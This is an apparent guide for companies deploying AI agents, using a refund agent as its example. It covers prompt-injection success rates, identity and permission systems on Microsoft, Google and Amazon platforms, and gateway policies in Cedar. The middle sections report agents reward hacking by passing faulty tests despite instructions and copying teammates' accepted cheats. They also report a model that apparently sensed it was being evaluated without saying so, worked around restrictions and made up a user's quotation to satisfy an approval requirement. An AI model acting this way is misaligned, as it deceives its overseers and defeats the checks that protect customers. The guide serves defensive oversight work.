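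Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker, at 56.87 per cent. Safety filters passed about 64 per cent of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a response from that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. A company that has chosen a model for its resistance to attack therefore also needs to know which model answers the requests that filters redirect.

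An agent's vulnerability to prompt injection also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when it operated a graphical interface. The refund agent's exposure therefore depends partly on how it reaches the payment system. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

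### When agents can see each other's work

Companies also let several agents work from a shared record, such as a case file or a code repository. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests what happens when one agent in such a group breaks a rule. The Harvard Business School study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the design and planned analysis of each experiment in advance.

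Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any workaround and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it.

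Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. All of them had the same instruction not to cheat. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

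Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did so if the system had already accepted it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

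Something similar could happen with refunds. Suppose a form requires a parcel tracking number that the customer has lost, and an agent types in zeros. The form goes through and the case is marked "resolved". Other agents that consult past cases now have an example of a broken rule that the system appears to have approved. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. A company should also test its agents as a group, because testing them one at a time would miss this effect.

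A laboratory study cannot show how often this happens in companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, whereas most refunds can be settled within the rules. The habit also faded when a new agent took over a job with only the first agent's notes. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the least resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models to prompt injection in Anthropic's July card. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

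### The case for a better model

The Opus 5.5 result suggests that a company could solve much of the problem by buying a better model. A model that makes half as many mistakes causes half as many breaches in every task, including tasks that no policy covers.

Better judgement also helps where the written rules fall short. Suppose a widow asks for a refund on headphones that her late husband ordered, and his card account is closed. A policy that allows refunds only to the original card would correctly block the payment, but this would not resolve her request. A capable model can also recognise the situation, explain it to her kindly and pass the case to an employee. Kang and colleagues add that many required steps, such as diagnosing a fault before giving advice, take place in conversation. These steps need not involve a tool call that changes anything, so a check on such calls would not catch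 an agent that skips them.

Newer models are not better in every respect, though. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, ignored explicit constraints less than the company's earlier models. But it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify, which is a serious weakness in an agent that pays out money. In Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, but a single task can involve dozens of responses. In one case, it made up a quotation from the user to meet a requirement for the user's approval.

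### Testing before release

No public benchmark contains the payments company's own rules, so the company has to test its agent itself. It can start with simulated cases, using invented customers and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. To test the €200 limit, it would try refunds of €199, €200 and €201, then two refunds of €150 on one €150 order, then an order with planted instructions in the "reason for return" field.

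Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate test cases automatically from a structured description of an industry's regulations. Each rule produces at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation, with extra cases on either side of any numerical threshold. In a trial with 1,800 scenarios, their method covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, leaving about half untested. The common method of inventing types of customer covered 33.1 per cent. The advantage of Tuan and Sanyal's method over asking a model to write test cases was not statistically reliable.

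The next stage is often shadow mode, in which the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money laundering risks. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault was in the software around the model, so a better model might not have helped.

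After that, the payments company could let the agent propose refunds for an employee to send, then let it pay a small share of them on its own, and widen its powers if the results remain good. Tuan and Sanyal would require more test cases and a higher pass mark at each step towards independence. They also propose a certificate that ties the test results to one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) proposes scoring agents in 12 areas, including tool use and behaviour when something fails, so that weak controls are visible even when an agent succeeds at its task. These are researchers' proposals, and Tuan and Sanyal point out that enterprise agents still have no equivalent of the verification standards for aircraft software.

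Tests before release have gaps even at the companies that build the models. Anthropic says its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Its analysis of Mythos 5.1 also found signs that the model sometimes detects that it is being evaluated without mentioning this in its written reasoning. If a model follows rules more carefully when tested, its test results will overstate how well it complies in later use.

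### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 0.1 per cent of tasks. If it handles 10,000 tasks a day, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 breaches a day. The chance that a test of 1,000 tasks shows none at all is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The company therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no breaches in testing from an agent that will break a rule ten times a day in use. It would need about 3,000 test tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach.

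If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a breach, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent, or 30 breaches a day at 10,000 tasks a day. To be equally confident that the agent commits no more than one breach a day, the company would need about 30,000 test tasks without a breach.

These figures assume that breaches occur at random and that the test cases resemble real ones. The airline results suggest that failures often cluster in particular kinds of case. A test that leaves out those kinds will miss the failures however large it is, while a few well-chosen cases may reveal them. The company also needs to consider how serious the breaches are, since ten forgotten notices a day are much less serious than ten payments to a fraudster.

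### Testing again after a change

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. If the company changes the model, it should repeat all the tests, because any behaviour may have changed. It may also need to rewrite the instructions, since those that corrected a fault in the old model may be useless or harmful in the new one. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared Anthropic's standing instructions for Fable 5.0 and 5.1 and found that the passage on lists and formatting had changed. Breunig attributes this to the need to allow for each model's quirks and for changes in the product.

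After changing the agent's instructions, the company should rerun the tests that the new wording could affect and a sample of the others, since a sentence about goodwill vouchers may alter how the agent handles refunds. When the company adds a tool, it should test the combinations of actions the tool makes possible, such as reading a customer's record and then emailing it to an outsider. If the tool brings in text from outside, the company should also repeat its prompt injection tests, because attackers have another place to plant instructions.

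This work has to be repeated often. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by 11 November. The company using the agent can automate the test runs, but an employee still has to judge whether an unexpected result is a breach. If the company has locked the model version, it can keep the old agent in service until the new one has passed, and then start by moving a small share of cases to the new one.

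## Whose authority does an agent act under?

Better models and more testing make a breach less likely, and permissions limit the damage if one happens. Whose permissions an agent uses determines what it can open and whose name an investigator later finds attached to its actions.

### Delegated access and own access

Suppose Marta, a support employee at the payments company, asks the refund agent to handle a complaint. With delegated access, the agent reads the customer's file using Marta's permissions. It can access at most what she can, and the company can restrict it further, for example by letting it read customer files but not her email. Each request carries Marta's identity, so the refund can be traced to her.

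This works only as well as the company manages Marta's own permissions. Say she moved from payroll to support two years ago and nobody removed her old access. She has no reason to open the salary folder and may have forgotten that she can. But an agent searching for a customer called Keller might open every document containing that name, including the payslip of a colleague called Keller. Microsoft (2026) warned at its Ignite conference in November that agents inherit unnecessary privileges, so permissions a company should have removed become a security problem once it uses agents.

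When no employee is signed in overnight, the refund agent uses its own access. Marta's old payroll access therefore no longer matters, but the records now name only a piece of software. To find a responsible person, an investigator has to work out who set up the agent, who wrote its instructions and who, possibly a customer, sent the message that started the run.

Giving an agent its own access can also give employees powers they should not have. If a trainee may not issue refunds but can chat with an agent that may, the trainee can get a refund issued by asking the agent. The payment system receives a valid request from the agent and has no information about the trainee. The company then has to build its own check on who may ask the agent for what, whereas delegated access would apply the trainee's limits automatically.

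Some agents use both arrangements. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that normally acts for a signed-in user but signs in as itself to send text messages, because users have no access to the messaging service. The records of a single refund can therefore be split between Marta's name and the agent's.

### How Microsoft Entra gives an agent an identity

Many companies use Microsoft Entra to manage staff accounts and sign-ins. Entra Agent ID extends it to agents, starting with a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint records the agent's name, its publisher and the permissions that all agents of this kind share. It also holds the credentials, such as a certificate, that the agent's software uses to prove to Entra that it is genuine.

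The company creates an agent identity from the blueprint for each agent it puts into service. The payments company might have one blueprint for refund agents and separate identities for its agents in France, Germany and Spain. Each identity can have different permissions, but Microsoft doesn't give them their own credentials, so they rely on the blueprint to obtain tokens. An administrator can use the blueprint to apply a rule to all the refund agents or switch them all off.

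Some systems accept only user accounts, so an agent identity can also have one. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes accounts with a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisation chart. The accounts have no passwords, and Microsoft exempts them from multifactor authentication because an agent cannot confirm a sign-in on a phone.

Agents don't always have separate identities. According to Microsoft, a company's agents in a Microsoft Foundry project share one identity until the company publishes them. If an unpublished agent works with real customer data, the company can't tell from the identity alone which agent in the project opened a file.

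An agent can sign in as itself, on behalf of a user, or through its own user account. In all three cases, the blueprint first presents its credentials to Entra and requests an exchange token naming one agent identity. An agent signing in as itself exchanges this token for one that gives access to a company system. An agent acting on behalf of a user must also present a token from the signed-in user. An agent using its own user account first obtains a second token for its agent identity, then presents both tokens to get a third for the account.

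### Following the tokens through one refund

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the delegated flow token by token. For Marta's refund, it works like this:

1. Marta signs in to the support app, which obtains a token from Entra. The token names Marta as the user and the refund agents' blueprint as its intended recipient.
2. The app passes Marta's token to the agent's software.
3. The blueprint presents its credentials to Entra and receives an exchange token that names the French refund agent.
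4. The French refund agent sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to the refund system.
5. Entra checks that both tokens belong to the same blueprint and that the exchange token names this agent. It then issues a new token for the refund system.

The agent cannot forward Marta's original token to the refund system, because the token was issued for a different recipient. If the agent also needs the customer database, it must request another token, so an administrator can allow access to one system and block access to the other.

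The final token contains separate fields for the user and the agent. The table follows Microsoft's list of fields. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, who write for the security firm Semperis, ran all three flows and found the user and agent identifiers where Microsoft says they should be.

| Field | Delegated access | Own access | Agent's user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `oid`: whose access the token grants | Marta | The refund agent | The agent's user account |
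| `azp` or `appid`: which software is acting | The refund agent | The refund agent | The refund agent |
| `idtyp`: type of account | User | App | User |
| Field that lists the permissions | `scp` | `roles` | `scp` |
| `xms_sub_fct`: extra facts about the account | No agent code | 11, for an agent identity | 13, for an agent's user account |

If the refund system stores only `oid`, its records will look as if Marta made the refund by hand. If it also stores `azp`, they can show that the French refund agent acted for her. An agent with its own user account will look like an employee in any system that ignores the code 13. The company needs to check which fields each system keeps, especially because Microsoft's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other accounts by default.

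Even a complete record shows only that the agent used Marta's authority, not that she wanted this refund. If planted text in the complaint led the agent to pay a fraudster, the token would contain the same fields. The agent can also act while Marta is away, because Microsoft lets an agent renew its delegated access and continue working in the background.

### Why one blueprint can expose every agent under it

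The blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identities hold most of the permissions, so an attacker who gains control of the blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for every agent created from it. If the company uses the same blueprint for its refund agents and an agent that pays suppliers, the attacker can use the permissions of both. Compass Security tested the system in 2026 and found that a blueprint can always create new agents, which receive any permissions the company has approved for inheritance.

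In Compass Security's tests, the blueprint's owners and people with either of two administrator roles could make every change the firm tried on the blueprint, including adding credentials. An owner is typically a developer or IT employee, whose account the company may protect less carefully than an administrator's. An outside vendor that supplies an agent may hold the blueprint and its credentials, so a break-in at the vendor could expose its customers' agents.

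Microsoft refuses to give agents some of the most powerful permissions, but this provides only partial protection. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, Microsoft blocked 97. Some of the 944 it allowed gave an agent similar power to those it blocked. Inherited permissions are also easy to miss in a review because they do not appear on the agent identity. A reviewer has to compare what the blueprint lets its agents inherit with what an administrator has approved.

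The company can limit the damage by giving agents with very different powers separate blueprints and by keeping the number of owners small. Microsoft also recommends using a managed identity, whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically, instead of a secret that a developer has to store. Separate blueprints mean more work for administrators but let them stop one kind of agent without interrupting the rest. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, disabling a blueprint blocks its existing agents and prevents anyone from creating new ones from it.

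### Conditional Access and its exceptions

Entra can check certain conditions before it issues a token, a feature called Conditional Access. For example, a company can require Marta to confirm her identity with a second factor before an agent reads her email, or block agents that Microsoft rates as high-risk. The rules that apply depend on whose access the token grants, which leads to several exceptions:

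- When an agent acts for Marta, only rules aimed at Marta apply. Rules aimed at agents have no effect.
- Rules for "all users" do not cover agents' user accounts, and neither do rules for agent identities. Microsoft has a separate option for these accounts, which is still in preview.
- A rule for a blueprint covers all its agent identities, including future ones, but again not their user accounts.
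- No rule applies if the agent signs in to a system with an API key, a fixed code that works like a password, because the agent never asks Entra for a token.
- Conditional Access also does not apply when a company uses Entra's "security defaults", a basic set of protections.
- Entra exempts the requests a blueprint makes to create agents and the exchange of tokens between the blueprint and the agent. It still checks the agent's request for the final token.

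A rule that blocks "all users" from signing in outside the office network does not cover agents that have mailboxes. Administrators could easily overlook this exception because they would probably expect the rule to cover every account with a mailbox.

Entra checks Conditional Access conditions when it issues or renews a token, although some systems can also react to certain events between those checks. An agent could therefore make a hundred refunds with one token after passing a single check. Conditional Access can stop an agent from reaching the refund system, but the company needs another control to limit the size or number of refunds.

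### Identity on Google's and Amazon's platforms

Google Cloud gives each agent its own certificate, which is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically. An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy, but Google ties the tokens for its own cloud services to the agent's certificate, so the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key. A thief who copies a token from a log file can't use it on another computer. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, the platform verifies that the agent holds the key before the gateway checks whether the agent may access the system it is trying to reach.

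Binding a token to an agent does not stop planted text from misleading that agent. Google stores users' passwords and tokens in a vault called the auth manager, which offers some protection against an agent revealing them. When the agent runs with Google's gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts these credentials and the agent never sees them.

By default, Google does not let several programs share an agent's identity. Because it ties identity more closely to the agent, an identical replacement for a deleted agent gets a new identity, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. The old grants remain in the customer's policies, with no effect, until someone removes them.

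Amazon's AgentCore Identity similarly gives an agent a "workload identity", keeps its credentials for outside services in a vault, and lets it act for a user or for itself. To reach Amazon's cloud services, the agent uses a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. Several agents can use the same role, so a company that wants to tell them apart and limit them individually should give each agent its own role.

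An agent may soon have identities with two vendors. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents on Amazon's, Google's, Salesforce's and several other platforms would automatically receive an Entra Agent ID, with the rollout due to finish in December. But Entra's Conditional Access protects only systems that use Entra for sign-in, so blocking an agent in Entra would not in itself remove its Amazon role. A company running such an agent needs a shutdown procedure that covers both identities.

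### Least privilege when the steps are not known in advance

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions it needs for its work. This is fairly easy for the refund agent, which needs only its three tools. It is harder if the company asks the agent to resolve any customer complaint. One complaint may require parcel tracking and another the warranty register, and the company cannot list the necessary tools beforehand because the model chooses the steps. If the company provides 12 tools to be safe, there are 66 pairs of tools instead of 3, and any pair might allow a forbidden combination of actions.

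Microsoft advises companies to start with a short list of essential permissions and add others as needed. The company learns which permissions are missing when an agent's request is refused, but the customer has to wait while someone decides whether to allow it. After enough such delays, managers may be tempted to grant broad access. A setting in Entra makes this easy by letting agents inherit every delegated permission their blueprint has for a system, including any an administrator adds later.

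When an agent's exact needs are unclear, Google's Principal Access Boundary can set an outer limit on its access. Hemrajani explains in *What's new in IAM* that the boundary defines resources the agent can never reach, whatever other permissions it receives. The payments company could rule out payroll and legal files and still let the complaints agent use customer systems. It could also divide the work, with one agent sorting complaints and others handling refunds or warranties under narrower permissions, although information could still pass between them.

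Another approach is to make permissions temporary. Microsoft's access packages bundle group memberships, permissions to use other software and administrative roles, and give the bundle an end date. According to Microsoft, an administrator can assign a package directly, or a sponsor or the agent itself can request one. A company can require up to three stages of approval. Before the package expires, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access.

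This is a sensible default, since an agent nobody remembers will eventually lose its permissions. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* notes that permissions assigned directly to an agent lack these expiry and approval controls. However, a sponsor who knows the refund agent will stop working on Friday has a strong reason to extend its access without much thought. The packages also can't give agents roles in individual SharePoint sites or in SAP, the business software many companies use for their accounts, so the company has to limit that access in some other way.

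In November, Microsoft began previewing just-in-time access for agents, which lets a company grant a powerful permission only for the task at hand. The complaints agent, for example, could get access to the warranty register for one case and lose it afterwards. Someone still has to decide which requests to approve, and a permission such as "may issue refunds" doesn't limit the amount or the recipient, however briefly the agent holds it.

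### What a sponsor can know about an agent's work

Entra requires at least one sponsor when someone creates a blueprint or an agent identity. Microsoft separates this role from the owner's, which is to manage the technical settings. The sponsor should understand the agent's purpose, decide whether the company still needs the agent and request access for it. During a security incident, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour is normal. Being named as sponsor does not by itself determine a person's legal responsibility.

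If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor. The refund agent could therefore have a sponsor who knows its software well but has never handled a refund. A company can also make a group the sponsor, which provides cover when a member is on holiday but makes it less clear who should act.

Microsoft says Entra automatically transfers the sponsor role to the sponsor's manager when a sponsor leaves the company. But Microsoft also lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for employees who leave or change jobs. A company should test the transfer with a trial account before relying on it. The transfer keeps a name on the record, but the manager may know nothing about the agent and may inherit several other agents at the same time.

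A portal shows sponsors information about an agent's access and activity, but they cannot follow most of its work. Take again the refund agent that breaks a rule in ten of its 10,000 daily tasks. At one minute per task, reading them all would take 167 hours. If the sponsor spends 20 minutes a day reading 20 randomly chosen tasks, the chance of finding at least one breach that day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{20} \approx 0.02$$

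Over a five-day week, the chance is still only about 10 per cent. A sponsor can do more with daily totals and alerts. An extra €57,000 in refunds overnight would stand out, as would a sudden rise in payments to new bank accounts, but a single €110 refund to a fraudster probably would not. A company can reasonably expect a sponsor to know the agent's purpose, permissions and usual pattern of work, but it needs automatic checks to catch individual breaches.

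Sponsors can act quickly when they notice a problem. They can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page of automated summaries of changes to Microsoft's documentation. In May, Microsoft (2026) staff told customers that companies still had to handle periodic reviews of agents manually. Microsoft has since introduced preview policies that can require regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. A related policy notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This inactivity policy helps with forgotten agents but doesn't stop an active agent from making bad payments.

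### Which features are ready to use

Several of these controls are still in preview, so the vendor may change them before the final release. This is awkward for a company that has to show an auditor that a control worked the same way all year. Entra Agent ID itself is generally available, as Microsoft has announced, and the title of Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) indicates that it reached this stage by 1 May. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* also records that Microsoft removed preview labels from some of its agent governance pages in the autumn.

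| Feature | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Entra blueprints and agent identities | Generally available |
| Entra's step-by-step wizard for creating agent identities | Preview |
| Access packages for agents | Available; some preview labels removed in autumn 2026 |
| Conditional Access for agent identities | Available with additional licences |
| Conditional Access option for agents' user accounts | Preview |
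| Reconfirmation and inactivity policies | Preview |
| Just-in-time access for agents | Preview since November 2026 |
| Entra identities for agents on other vendors' platforms | Preview; rollout due to finish in December 2026 |
| Google Agent Identity | Generally available on Google's agent runtime |
| Google's auth manager and Principal Access Boundary | Preview when Google announced them at its Next '26 conference |

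## How does a platform block actions that break a rule?

A permission to issue refunds doesn't limit the amount or the recipient, so companies set those limits with policies at the gateway. Most policies apply to one call at a time, for example by refusing a refund that is too large. Rules about a series of calls are harder to enforce, because the gateway needs a record of what the agent has already done.

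### A refund policy in Cedar

On Amazon's AgentCore, companies write policies in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for access decisions. Once a company connects its policies to a gateway, the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits. It also blocks any call that a policy forbids, even if another policy permits it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example with refunds in dollars. One policy permits refunds of less than $500, and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The gateway would decide three requests like this:

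| Request | Does the permission apply? | Does the prohibition apply? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120, ordered 10 days ago | Yes | No | Allowed |
| $120, ordered 120 days ago | Yes | Yes | Refused, because the prohibition wins |
| $650, ordered 10 days ago | No | No | Refused, because nothing permits it |

The order of the company's policies makes no difference, so putting a permission above the 90-day rule doesn't cancel it. The platform would also block a refund of exactly $500, because the permission covers only smaller amounts. The policy is therefore slightly wrong if the company's rules allow refunds of "up to $500".

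Refusing by default also protects the company when someone forgets to write a policy. If a developer adds a tool for issuing gift cards, the refund agent can't use it until a policy permits it. Someone will soon complain if the agent lacks a permission it needs, but if the platform allowed actions by default, the company might not notice a missing prohibition until it had lost money.

Cedar has no loops and does not store information about earlier calls, which keeps decisions fast and makes policies easier to analyse. Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards, according to AWS's *Limitations*, so the company would have to check the exact format of a bank reference elsewhere.

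### Facts from the token and values from the model

The gateway reads some facts from the access token sent with a request. When a customer or employee signs in, the identity system puts details such as their name and role into the token and adds a cryptographic signature. If anyone alters the token, the signature no longer matches. The model therefore can't give a customer a higher status by writing that the customer has it.

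The model supplies the amount, order number and recipient. In another of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The gateway reads the customer's status from the token and the quantity from the model's tool call. It can refuse the discount if the quantity is below 50, but it can't check whether the customer asked for 50.

This affects the 90-day rule because the order date also comes from the tool call. If the model enters last week's date for an order from last year, either by mistake or because it followed planted instructions, the gateway will allow the refund. The payments company should have the refund tool look up the date itself, or require the date in the call to match the one the order system returned earlier.

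When the refund agent uses its own credentials, the access token contains information about the agent, not the customer. Any rule about the customer then depends on values supplied by the model or on another check inside the tool.

### Finding mistakes in the policies

Administrators can describe a policy in plain English and have a model translate it into Cedar. Amazon's software first compares the translated policy with the gateway's list of tools and rejects any reference to a tool or input that doesn't exist. It then turns the policy into a mathematical formula and searches for conditions that are impossible or always true.

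For example, someone who wants to permit refunds for Gold or Platinum customers might write a policy that requires a customer to be both. No customer can be both, so the policy permits nothing. Another faulty policy permits orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is every order. The software also compares policies with each other. A policy that permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers has no effect if another policy forbids them all refunds under $500.

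The same analysis can show what an edit changes. AWS describes a rule that excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. An administrator adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the gateway would previously have refused, even though the longer rule looks stricter.

Amazon's gateway also leaves a tool off the list it gives the model if the policies would refuse every possible call to that tool. This makes the model less likely to waste steps on a forbidden tool. If planted text names the tool and the model tries to call it, the gateway still refuses the call. A tool that the agent may use in some cases stays on the list, so hiding tools doesn't stop an agent that may issue small refunds from attempting an oversized one.

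None of these checks can show that a policy expresses what the company meant. If the company allows returns for 30 days and an administrator types 90, the policy can be consistent and readable but still wrong. *AutoCedar* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having people review a plan of the intended rules before a model writes the policy in Cedar. Software then checks the policy against the plan. This produced the correct policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. In every completed run that failed, the mistake was in the plan. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses a different rule language, warns that a rule can give the same answer every time without being correct or complete. It recommends testing the rules with scenarios that someone else has written.

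### Google's gateway and trial runs

Google's Agent Gateway also denies access by default. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, administrators can grant an agent access to particular tools and distinguish tools that only read data from those that can change it. The payments company could let its complaints agent read the warranty register but not edit it. For other limits, a company can connect its own decision software or another supplier's product.

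Google's gateway enforces access permissions when an agent calls another system, but not when a client sends a request to an agent. It can still filter the content of client requests. The gateway can read details such as the tool's name only in requests that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For other web traffic, a company may have to apply its detailed rules in the receiving system.

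Both platforms let a company try out rules before enforcing them. Google offers an audit-only mode, called a dry run, for its access checks. On Amazon, a company can run a single policy or a whole set in LOG_ONLY mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the gateway evaluates the policy on real requests and records how often it would have changed the decision. The payments company could use this to see how many customers a 30-day limit would affect, including those returning Christmas presents in January.

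If the number of decisions a policy would change stays at zero, AWS treats that as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But the number would also stay at zero if the policy didn't work. If someone wants to forbid refunds above $5,000 but types 50,000, the error may never show up in ordinary traffic. The company should also send test requests that the policy is meant to refuse.

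The two LOG_ONLY settings can also mislead an administrator, because a policy marked "active" blocks nothing if the company has put the whole set of policies in LOG_ONLY. Anyone checking whether a control was in force needs to look at both settings.

### Filters for suspicious content

Cedar can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't detect an instruction planted in a customer's message, so platforms use content filters for this. A filter is usually a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to contain an attack, sensitive data or other unwanted material. Google's filter is Model Armor, and Amazon's is Bedrock Guardrails. Companies have been able to use Bedrock Guardrails inside gateway policies since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

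A company might refuse any text that scores above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary messages. AWS recommends collecting scores from real traffic in LOG_ONLY mode, labelling a sample as harmless or malicious, and then choosing the threshold.

Even an accurate filter can block more ordinary messages than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 messages a day and ten contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages would block nine of the ten attacks, along with about 100 ordinary messages from honest customers. These figures are invented, but a company can do the same calculation with its own.

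The missed attack might still fail at the next check, for example if a policy allows refunds only to the original card. Kaptein and colleagues point out a different weakness of filters that check one step at a time. Such a filter may detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent wrote the email after reading a confidential file.

### Taking the path into account

To describe rules that depend on earlier steps, Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a mathematical function:

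$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $\pi_j$ is one of the company's policies, $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path so far, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ stands for facts the company keeps about all its agents, such as which ones have read information about a pending deal. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break that policy.

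Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, not the path, the details of the action or the facts about other agents. The result is 0 if the agent's list of allowed actions includes that type and 1 if it doesn't.

An agent might be allowed to read company files and send email. In one run, it reads a public price list and emails it to a customer. In another, it reads a confidential file and then emails someone outside the company. Access control permits the email both times because sending email is on the agent's list of allowed actions.

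Kaptein and colleagues suggest a policy that records the sensitivity level of the most sensitive material an agent has read during the task. When the agent tries to send something outside the company, the policy divides that level by the highest possible level. On a scale up to 5, a price list at level 0 gives 0/5 = 0, and a confidential file at level 4 gives 4/5 = 0.8. The company might block an email at 0.8 or ask an employee to approve it. The gateway doesn't need to reread the whole path, because it can store the highest level so far and update it after each step.

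This policy can be too strict. If an agent reads a confidential file and then tries to send a harmless appointment reminder, the policy blocks the email because it tracks what the agent has read, but not whether the email contains any of it.

A company will usually have several policies, so Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score for the proposed action:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

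If one policy gives a score of 0.8 and another gives 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the two risks are independent. They are not independent when both policies respond to the same confidential file, so the formula may count the same risk twice. The formula also turns ten scores of 0.1 into a combined score of about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would block.

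A bigger problem is knowing whether the probabilities are accurate. To confirm that 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of a violation, a company would need many recorded paths labelled as violations or not. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that these records don't yet exist at the necessary scale, and that their own product uses the scores to indicate severity. They expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules, such as "no external email after reading deal data", which avoid the problem.

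The company must also decide what happens if the system that checks policies stops working. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should stop too wherever regulation requires the check. This prevents unchecked payments, but it also means a fault in the policy system would halt every refund.

### Dogwood: rules about earlier calls

Cedar uses the agent's identity and the details of the proposed call, so it can do more than the simple access control in the formula. But it ignores the path of actions that led to the call. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which studies how to turn agents' instructions into Cedar, identifies this as a limitation for rules about the order of actions. In the summer of 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can use a session's history. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so companies can keep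 their existing ones.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent send money only to an account it has looked up. When the agent looks up a customer, the gateway records the account number returned. When the agent later proposes a transfer, the gateway searches the past hour of the session for a successful lookup that returned the same number. If it finds none, it refuses the transfer.

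This rule stops the agent from paying an account number that the model invented or copied from a planted message. It doesn't verify that the recipient is the right one. An attacker who is also a customer could plant text instructing the agent to look up the attacker's record first, and the transfer would then satisfy the rule. The payments company would need a stricter version that compares the recipient with the account on the order being refunded.

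Another of AWS's rules limits the total. It adds up the transfers in the past five minutes of the session, including the proposed one, and forbids the new transfer if the sum reaches 3,000. With transfers of 1,000, the third one fails:

| Transfer within five minutes | Total including this transfer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1,000 | 1,000 | Allowed |
| Second, 1,000 | 2,000 | Allowed |
| Third, 1,000 | 3,000 | Refused |

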